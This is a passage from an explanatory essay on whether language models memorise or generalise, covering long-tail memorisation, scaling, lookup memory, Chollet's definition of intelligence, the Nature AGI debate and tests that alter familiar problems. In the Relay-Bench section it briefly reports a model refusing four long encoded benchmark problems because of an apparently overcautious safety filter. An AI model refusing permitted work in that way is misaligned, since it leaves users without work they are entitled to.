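The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the proof's assumptions hold for typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, giving each network a different random 70% of the training images. They then compared the networks that had seen a particular image with those that hadn't, to estimate how far that image was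 memorised and how much it helped with each test image.

About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, but the networks kept most of their accuracy without them.

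Feldman and Zhang removed from CIFAR-100 only the memorised training images that had a large effect on some test image of the same category. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images that the removed images had helped most, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. In most pairs, the training image looked like the test image it affected. The strongest effects were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same set, an accident of how people collected the data. However, more than 80% of the effects were weaker than these.

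Not every stored example is useful in this way. *SoK* (2023), another survey, notes that a model probably memorises all its rare examples, including low-quality and mislabelled ones that don't help with any test case.

The experiments support the theory, but they also show that each stored case helps with few others. A memorised picture of an odd-looking bee helps a network recognise another bee that looks much like it. A person can often handle a rare case without having stored one, for instance by identifying an okapi from a written description. Feldman's theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it applies where the rest of the data doesn't reveal the answer. The second premise is therefore true only of cases that a system can't work out from what it already knows.

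### Why better prediction is better compression

*The Scaling Hypothesis* draws almost the opposite lesson from the long tail. Gwern argues that if only real reasoning can deal with the endless variety of rare situations, as critics often say, then a model that deals with them must have learned to reason. The two views are compatible if some rare cases are isolated and others have something in common. Gwern accepts that memorising the answer may be the best option for the rarest problems. Generalisation is useful for problems that resemble others, but not too closely.

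The case for expecting a network to find what such problems have in common starts from the link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding is a method that turns any predictor of text into a compressor:

1. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. For each token, the sender divides the current interval in proportion to the model's probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token.
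3. At the end, the sender transmits just enough binary digits to pick out the final interval.
4. The receiver, who has the same model, divides the intervals in the same way and reads off the tokens.

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval is 1/64 wide, which takes about 6 bits to specify. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would need only about 3 bits. This total is the penalty that training reduces, measured in bits.

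Gwern gives a rough picture of what a model has to learn as its predictions improve:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and some punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
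| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader can predict |

The abilities a model learns later barely reduce its average prediction error. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" when continuing a sentence about Janelle improves by less than 0.02 bits per character over one that chooses at random. Gwern therefore thinks eliminating the last few tenths of a bit of error requires most of what we call intelligence, because the only remaining errors involve things like causation, people's intentions and long arguments.

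Limited storage matters because memorising is easier at first. A table of a few thousand sums may take up less of a network than a general method for adding. But there are about 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, and storing all their sums would take roughly 17 trillion bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, that would require nearly 5 trillion parameters. As the examples accumulate, the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them, as it did in the grokking experiments.

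However, a model only has to predict the sums that occur in its training text, which are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. It could store these compactly using a collection of heuristics, without learning the right rule. Pressure to compress makes a network find some shared structure, but not necessarily a general one.

### The scaling hypothesis and its predictions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in his 2019 post "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" that a model has to learn about the world in order to predict text about it. He was impressed that GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could translate and summarise a little, but he didn't think it was very capable yet. (Roughly) Daily quotes his judgment that "a brain running at 5% capacity" was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

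A year later OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times larger and could pick up some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Gwern contrasted this with DeepMind's "weak" version, in which researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind before scaling up.

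Gwern also listed reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything deeper, or its design might be incapable of abstraction. Even if a perfect predictor would have to be intelligent, training might never produce one.

People often answer the charge that GPT-3 just memorised the internet by saying that it trained on most of its text only once. Gwern points out that it trained for about half an epoch, so much of the dataset went unused. When a model trains on each passage once, its penalty on that passage measures how well it predicts text it hasn't yet trained on, so a steadily falling penalty can't come from repeated training on the same passages. GPT-3's penalty could still have fallen partly through memorisation, because popular passages occur on many web pages and OpenAI repeated some sources,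 such as Wikipedia, several times.

The predictions have done well overall. Gwern asked in 2020 whether GPT-3 would start a race towards models 100 times larger, trained on many kinds of data and then by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding. An October 2025 editor's note on his essay answers "Roughly, yes". He was wrong about DeepMind, which he expected to spend another decade or two copying the brain piece by piece. Google's Gemini models are large networks of the kind he thought DeepMind would neglect.

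The hypothesis predicts the penalty much better than it predicts abilities. Gwern used OpenAI's formula for GPT-3 to estimate that 1,000 times more computation would reduce the penalty from about 1.73 to 1.24, but he said he didn't know what a model that good would be able to do.

The sceptical LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* forecast that bigger models would be useful but no "smarter" than GPT-2, and that they would stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning score and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis are hard to reconcile with that forecast. But by then developers had added reinforcement learning on checked answers, so the progress since 2020 is strong evidence for scaling combined with further training, and weaker evidence that text prediction alone would have been enough.

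### Recombining stored pieces

In a sense, recombination can solve almost anything. Every step of a proof in Lean follows from a fixed set of rules, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would recombine known kinds of step. The difficulty is choosing among the combinations. With 1,000 possible steps, there are 10³⁰ ten-step chains, and nearly all of them are useless. A system that stores patterns therefore also needs a way to judge which ones to combine.

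*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's theory, suggesting that a model can use what it has memorised about separate rare features when they occur together in a new combination. Researchers can study the link between memorisation and ability more directly by giving a language model a separate memory and seeing which of its abilities improve.

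Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues did this in 2019 with the nearest-neighbour language model. They ran a trained model over its training text and recorded its internal state at every position, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the program finds the recorded states closest to the current one and checks what followed them. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

*p* = *λ* × *p*(neighbours) + (1 − *λ*) × *p*(model)

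Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, but "Paris" followed 80% of the nearest recorded states, weighted by closeness. With *λ* = 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.35. The memory improved the model's predictions without further training, especially for rare patterns such as names and facts. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes this line of work as an attempt "to generalize via memorization".

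Better prediction didn't lead to better reasoning, though. In a 2024 paper, Shangyi Geng, Wenting Zhao and Alexander Rush found that these models did well on tasks that only required recognising a pattern in the input, but struggled on tasks that required combining several pieces of information. They often failed even when the researchers made sure the memory returned the right material.

### Adding a lookup table to a language model

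Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reached a more encouraging result with a memory that the model learns to use during training. Their module, Engram, comes from DeepSeek and Peking University. It works as follows:

1. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters.
2. For each of these short sequences, eight hash functions (formulas that turn any input into a row number) select rows from large tables.
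3. The model fetches the rows, which contain numbers learned in training.
4. It compares them with its own calculation so far and computes a "gate" between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the rows don't suit the context.
5. It multiplies the fetched information by the gate and adds it to the calculation.

The gate tends to open at the end of familiar phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows in advance from cheap memory. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed a model by less than 3%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) recommends the design for pooled memory to reduce hardware costs.

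Cheng and colleagues started with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In a second version, they replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both versions had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion for each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third version had the same experts as the second but a larger table, with 18.5 billion parameters.

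| Test | No table | Table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| Facts about less famous things (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |
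| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.6% |

Adding lookup improved reasoning as well as recall. Scores rose by 5 points on the reasoning tasks, more than on either test of plain facts. More than tripling the size of the table raised most scores further, but not those for programming or mathematics. Cheng and colleagues attribute these exceptions to too little training. They trained one model of each kind, so the smaller differences could be noise.

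The lookup table seems to have improved reasoning by saving computation, while the rest of the network still did the reasoning. This is not quite what the fourth premise suggests. An ordinary language model uses roughly its first six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. A model that looks up common phrases in a table can use those layers for other work. When Cheng and colleagues compared the internal states of the two models, layer 5 of the model with the table was most similar to about layer 12 of the model without it.

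Cheng and colleagues tested different ways to divide the parameters, and the results support this interpretation. They fixed the model's total size and varied how much of the spare capacity (the parameters not used for a given token) went to the table. The model did best when the table got 20–25%. At 60%, it did about as well as a model with no table, and beyond that it did worse. They conclude that memory can't replace computation in this setting.

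They also switched the table off in a trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. They put less weight on the results for tasks that mix abilities, because a model trained with a table may behave erratically without it.

This is evidence that stored patterns and reasoning help each other, but not that one turns into the other. It also doesn't answer Chollet's objection, because Engram's tables, like the rest of the network, are fixed after training, and a larger store doesn't make a system quicker to learn something new.

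## The argument that intelligence is efficient learning, not stored skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. He would therefore say that a language model with a larger store of patterns has more skill but no more intelligence.

### A ratio of skill to information

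Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks and many possible courses of training. For a single task it comes down to:

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- **Skill** is how well the system performs after training.
- **Generalisation difficulty** runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that would still be missing if one already had the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training case right.
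- **Priors** are the share of a good solution that the system contained before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system received in training and had not yet absorbed. It uses the same unit, so a value of 1 is as much information as a whole solution contains.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. Both started with a tenth of what they needed, and each game gave both the same amount of new, relevant information.

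| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.9 | 900 |
| **Score** | **0.5** | **0.00056** |

The fast learner scores 900 times higher, although nobody could tell the two apart by watching them play. The ratio is a little under 1,000 because both started with the same priors. Any games the fast learner plays after reaching mastery don't lower its score, because they contain nothing new for it. Irrelevant data doesn't count either.

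To get an overall score, Chollet averages over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value them. He chooses human tasks, and rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible agents, because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb.

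Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because the formula, like Morris and colleagues' measure of memorisation, relies on shortest descriptions. Chollet meant the formula as a guide to designing better tests and said that other definitions might be equally valid.

One of his examples complicates the idea that compression leads to generalisation. Suppose a system has seen two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, but a program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would be right. Storing examples can therefore prepare a system for the future better than the shortest rule does. But if the third point had been labelled "false", the shortest rule would have been right. The two training points can't determine which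 method is better, so the system has to make some assumption about the world.

### How unlimited data can buy skill

A developer can raise a system's skill by building in the answers, without making it a better learner. If a developer writes a reply to every question a chatbot might get, the intelligence is the developer's, much as Block said of his conversation machine.

Training data can have the same effect. Chollet imagines a program with a table of video game situations, each paired with a good action. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies its action. With unlimited data, the table would always contain a close match, and the program could play any video game superbly. But it would be no better at handling situations unlike those in the table, because that depends on its rule for judging similarity, which more data doesn't change. In the formula,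 skill approaches its maximum while experience keeps growing, so the score falls towards zero.

His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

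The formula is harder to apply to a language model. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. If the learner is the training procedure, the finished model is its output and has no intelligence by definition. However, a language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt. If the trained model is treated as the learner, what it learned from its training text counts as priors, and only the part relevant to the new task goes into the formula. A model trained on trillions of words could therefore still get a high score by learning an unfamiliar task from three examples. On this reading, a language model can count as intelligent under the definition, depending on whether it can learn such tasks from so few examples.

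### Curves fitted to data

For years Chollet was confident that language models couldn't learn new skills from a prompt. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets" and compares them to a database that never changes after training. In his view, a language model has collected millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt works like an address. "How do you sort a list in Python? Answer like a pirate" fetches some knowledge about Python and a program for changing the style. Replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" leads to a nearby address and a slightly different answer. He argues that when a model seems to learn from examples in the prompt, it is retrieving a program it already had.

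He is right that a model is a curve fitted to data, but this doesn't show that it only retrieves programs. Nanda and colleagues' small network was also a fitted curve, and it had found a method of addition that worked for every pair of numbers in its table. To find out whether a model only retrieves programs, researchers have to examine it or test it on new problems.

Chollet changed his mind about some systems after seeing their results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he designed to measure learning on unfamiliar tasks. Making language models about 50,000 times larger between 2019 and 2025 raised their scores only from 0% to around 10%. But o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, did about as well as people. Chollet wrote that it was the first AI model to show signs of genuine fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge.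 He credits methods that let a system adapt while working on a problem, either by searching through possible chains of reasoning or by briefly training on the puzzle's examples. He still holds that scaling up text prediction would not have been enough.

Chollet had reservations about o3, partly because its best result cost more than $20,000 per puzzle. He thought this was more like cracking a code with a supercomputer than like human reasoning. But his 2019 formula counts information and leaves out computation, which he listed only as a possible addition. Under the original formula, the cost of o3's computation is irrelevant, and the amount of relevant practice it had had is what matters.

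Chollet's more recent account of intelligence also gives stored knowledge a larger role than his criticism of language models might suggest. He thinks the world's apparent variety comes from a fairly small number of reusable ideas, as a kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few beads. In his view, intelligence consists of extracting these ideas from experience efficiently and recombining them on the spot. He accepts that ordinary deep learning extracts them, though very inefficiently, but says it lacks the ability to recombine them on the spot. He would add a search for short programs, guided by a neural network. This is close to the claim that recombining stored pieces can solve new problems, but Chollet doesn't expect storing more pieces to produce the ability to recombine them.

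### How much data a child uses

Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small datasets, set a limit of 100 million words. They based it on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, or roughly 110,000 times the BabyLM limit.

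This comparison leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. Counting the raw signal from the senses can make a child's data look comparable to a language model's. Gwern thinks the raw signal is a poor measure because most of it is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. He says attempts to measure the information in an image usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

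Blind people are also a problem for the argument from the senses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates, without having checked the figure, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else, except at things that directly require sight. The amount of visual data therefore can't explain most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and deep learning. Other kinds of experience might still matter, since a blind child can handle objects and feel and hear what happens.

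Evolution may also have given children a head start. Chollet thinks it can't have supplied much knowledge specific to humans, because natural selection transfers information to genes very slowly and can record only features of the environment that stay stable for a long time. The genome's size supports him. Its 3 billion or so base pairs, at 2 bits each, hold about 0.75 gigabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The model's 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.7 terabytes even after compression.

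But a small amount of information could be extremely valuable if it specified a good way to learn. Chollet treats inborn knowledge, such as the expectation that objects don't suddenly vanish, as a prior that lowers the score. He doesn't deduct anything for an inborn learning strategy, because he regards that as intelligence itself. So the millions of years it took for the strategy to evolve don't count against a child. This makes sense when comparing two learners as they are now, but an estimate of how much searching it takes to produce a good learner would have to include those years.

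Earlier learning raises a similar problem, as it did in LeCun's example of the 17-year-old learner driver. A fair comparison should also allow for what networks have already learned. Gwern argues that networks learn about as well as people or animals in narrow comparisons on small amounts of data. His examples include models that learned an unfamiliar language from a book, and transformers whose vision was compared with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. He finds it puzzling that networks still need so much data for their initial training.

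Another possible explanation is that children choose what to learn, by exploring and asking questions. Gwern doubts that they choose very well, since a child may watch the same video hundreds of times.

The factor of 110,000 is also misleading because the two learners don't end up with the same skills. Chollet says a fair comparison of efficiency requires the same tasks and level of skill. A large language model knows some law, chemistry and medicine in dozens of languages, whereas a 12-year-old can tidy a kitchen. A better measure would be how much data each needs to learn the same unfamiliar task, given what it already knows.

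### Whether models remember too much

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models resemble the first. As evidence, he described models that score well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and when asked to fix that, bring back the first. This anecdote can't show how large the difference between models and people is.

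Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested a cause to Patel a month earlier. He thinks models remember too much. They can recite a random sequence after training on it once or twice, and he argues that this distracts them from general patterns, which people have to look for because their memories are poor. He would like to remove much of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of ways of thinking, which he guessed might need only about a billion parameters.

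Gwern agrees that too much memorisation gets in the way of abstraction, but he proposes making networks much larger. He would train one with more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of very varied text. The size of each training step would repeatedly rise and fall. Large steps would push the network out of solutions that depend on precise memorised details, and small steps would let it settle into better ones. He expects such a network to remember little and do badly on most tests for a long time, until it finds general methods, as in grokking. Developers could then shrink it and teach it facts.

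He supports this with an analogy to people with exceptional memories. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian who could remember almost anything, found faces hard to recognise because they kept changing. Kim Peek memorised books as a small child but couldn't explain many common proverbs. Both men were unusual in other ways too, though, and Gwern acknowledges that in ordinary learning, memorising more seems to help people understand.

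A larger network trained in the usual way would not solve the problem. In his essay *the sample efficiency black hole*, Patel considers the hope that it might, since the brain has about 100 trillion synapses and leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. The 2022 "Chinchilla" study from DeepMind fitted this formula to a language model's average prediction penalty, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

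penalty = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

Patel points out that the terms for parameters and data are separate, so more parameters can only partly make up for less data. When a developer splits computation optimally between the two, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the size of the data term. Infinitely many parameters would eliminate the parameter term, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is far less than 110,000.

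Gwern can answer that the formula describes standard training, which he wants to change. He suggests testing his method on small models, using the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems. If it works, errors on those problems should fall faster with additional training than they do under standard training. He calls the proposal speculative and says almost nobody has tried anything like it on networks of that size.

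The experiments on grokking give some reason for doubt. Song and Ye's larger networks memorised faster than they generalised. At the capacity Morris and colleagues measured, a network the size of Gwern's could store its small training text about 100,000 times over, so it would generalise only if the training method stopped it from memorising the text. Grokking experiments also usually involve a single rule that fits all the data, and English text has no such rule.

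### The exchange in *Nature*

In the February 2026 *Nature* essay *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues reject efficiency as a test of intelligence. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence, which they define informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

They begin by removing requirements that no individual person meets. Johnson, writing for their university, lists these as perfection, mastery of every task and superhuman ability. They also think that an intelligent system needn't work like a human mind. They then consider three levels of evidence:

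1. Ordinary conversation and basic literacy. In a 2025 Turing Test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual people.
2. Expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

Chen and colleagues hold that the best models had reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, since that would exclude nearly everyone.

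Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes a reply to the objection that models need too much data. The reply is that somebody who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as somebody who reaches the same level in one. This is true of their skill, but many people would also say that the second player had more talent for chess, and Chollet's definition of intelligence is about that difference in talent.

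Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, give a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that Chen and colleagues confuse an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence with intelligence itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence means flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations.
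2. Tests measure performance in controlled conditions, and developers can train for them.
3. The same output can come from very different processes.
4. So good results, even on many tests, don't establish general intelligence.

A study cited in support of step 3 compared how language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. This difference is relevant because knowing when one might be wrong is useful in any unfamiliar situation.

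They also mention pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people and could do the same with new photographs. In their view, this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning. That is a demanding standard, since the pigeons did generalise in the ordinary sense of being right about new cases.

The argument supports its modest conclusion, but it doesn't show that a statistical approximation can't be generally intelligent. "Statistical" describes how training sets a network's parameters, and such training can produce an exact rule, as it did in Nanda and colleagues' network. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of weakening the original meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the older standard. But that definition is itself about performance, so it doesn't support their objection to judging intelligence by behaviour.

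The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for looking beyond behaviour in a comment on Daily Nous. He repeats the lookup-table objection but adds that we infer other people are intelligent partly because we know they are human and aren't reading answers from a phone. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after learning that somebody has been making convincing imitations. How engineers built a system therefore affects what we can infer from its answers.

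### Disagreements about facts and about the word

One way to separate the disagreements is to ask whether two people who agree on everything a system does and how it does it could still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Do models fail on problems unlike those in their training data? | Fact |
| When a model learns from a prompt, is it retrieving a program it already had? | Fact |
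| How much data do a child and a model need to learn the same new task? | Fact |
| Would a much larger network, trained differently, generalise as people do? | Fact |
| Do evolution and earlier learning count as experience? | Choice of what to measure |
| Is a slow learner with the same skills equally intelligent? | Word |
| Could a system be intelligent if it worked nothing like a mind? | Word |

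Chollet and Chen and colleagues could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a slow learner is intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a sensible middle position, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it is all there is to the "sprawling" idea. *Turing cycles* (2026) goes further and says that the biggest problem with the *Nature* essay is its question. Chollet's definition is useful for designing tests, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that if the definition is tied too closely to one kind of abstract puzzle, the tests could measure aptitude for those puzzles.

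The dispute over definitions doesn't affect what a system can do, but Chollet's definition also raises a factual question about whether a system can become general without learning efficiently. If developers could list nearly all the tasks that people do and get enough data for each, they could build a system that was general by Chen and colleagues' standard even if it learned very inefficiently. Chollet doubts that such a list is possible because people keep meeting situations that nobody anticipated. He is surely right that the list would never be complete, but it might not have to be if most new situations were close enough to old ones. How many situations the system would still fail to handle depends on how far models can go beyond their training data.

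## Tests that alter familiar problems

Researchers can test how far models can go beyond their training data by changing a problem that the models have probably seen. A change that leaves the underlying rule intact should lower a model's score if it recalls the answer, but leave the score about the same if it applies the rule. For example, researchers can ask for 47 + 35 in base 9, where the second column counts nines instead of tens. Seven plus five is one nine and three ones, so the answer is 83. A model that answers 82 has probably used ordinary arithmetic.

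### Other reasons for a lower score

A lower score on the altered problem isn't enough to show that the model was recalling answers, because the change can have other effects:

- **Greater difficulty.** Most people add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9, although they understand addition.
- **Unclear wording.** The altered question may be ambiguous, or may no longer make much sense.
- **Limits on the answer.** The model may run out of space, or answer in a form that the scoring program can't read.

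*Relay-Bench* (2026), a set of problems that combine several subjects, is an example of the last of these. Three leading models gave 90 responses, but only 50 contained a final answer that the grading program could read. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest readable answers, but only one of them was wrong. It also refused four very long problems in encoded text, apparently because of an overcautious safety filter. Its low score is therefore weak evidence about its reasoning.

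### From base 9 to the Tower of Hanoi

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models eleven familiar tasks with one assumption changed in each. The models had to do sums in bases other than 10, predict the output of Python programs that counted from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings in which knights and bishops had swapped places. The models usually did better than chance but much worse than on the ordinary versions. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood each change. These checks help to rule out unclear wording as the cause of the lower scores, but they don't rule out the possibility that the altered tasks were harder.

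GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, avoided most of the extra difficulty. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models' scores fell a little, and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this lowered the weakest models' scores by about 65 points and those of o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, by about 17. A child who has learned that every number in a school problem matters might make the same mistake.

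Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made puzzles larger instead of changing their content. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks one at a time between three pegs, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well with a few disks but failed completely with more, even when the prompt explained the method. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached the sizes they couldn't solve, although they hadn't reached their output limit.

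Alex Lawsen replied in a short paper he wrote partly as a joke, with Claude's help. He pointed out that the full list of moves for the largest towers wouldn't fit in the permitted output, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Models also did well when he asked them for a program that would print the moves. The output limit is a good explanation for failures with 15 disks, which need 32,767 moves, but a weaker one for failures with 10, which need only 1,023.

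Small errors can explain more of the pattern. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake ruins the solution:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0% |

As disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the model's accuracy collapses even though its understanding of the puzzle stays the same. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that local errors compound quickly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy in the prompt and asks for the position after every move, to distinguish choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

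In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The researchers did much of the planning, but the result shows that failure on a long tower can come from unreliable execution rather than an inability to apply the rule.

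The strongest reasoning models of 2026 keep track of changing situations much better than weaker models do. In one part of *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2%, 95.8% and 86.2% on three sets of problems, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.2%, 0.8% and 0%. Reasoning effort also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 11.2%, 1.5% and 0.5% at medium effort, and 64.8%, 44.5% and 22.2% at the highest setting tested. But more effort didn't always help. Claude Opus 5's score on the third set fell from 82.0% to 72.2% when its effort went from high to extra high.

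### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made problems easier instead of harder. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In their altered version he leaves on Monday, and the solution is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

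The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 such pairs, ten times each. They also gave 100 adults at Princeton University six items each, with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 91% relied on a trick that the riddle didn't need. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain these errors, because people found the altered versions easier. Some of the questions were odd, though. One describes a boat with more than one person on board and asks how that is possible, which encourages the reader to look for a trick.

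Fascendini and colleagues also tested the models' memory by giving them the first 40% of each real riddle and asking for the rest. The better the models remembered a riddle, the more often they solved it and the more often they got its altered version wrong, which is good evidence that the remembered riddle was interfering. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar mistake with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should switch doors after the host opens one without a prize. Several models still recommended switching in an altered version where it was wrong.

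However, all nine models answered the riddles with their reasoning modes off and could give only a one-sentence explanation, so the study shows how they respond when they answer almost immediately. Even then, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised when there was no trick and got 91% of all items right.

Besides recall, a model may fail altered problems because it relies on shortcuts that work for new items of the usual kind but not for altered ones. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found no link between how much of a benchmark a model had seen and how well it handled altered items. The evidence is incomplete, because the researchers had to search the training data of an earlier version of one model, OLMo, and their search could find only word-for-word copies.

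### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Chess lets researchers vary familiarity without changing the rules, and a chess program can score every answer. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used 500 positions of each of three types:

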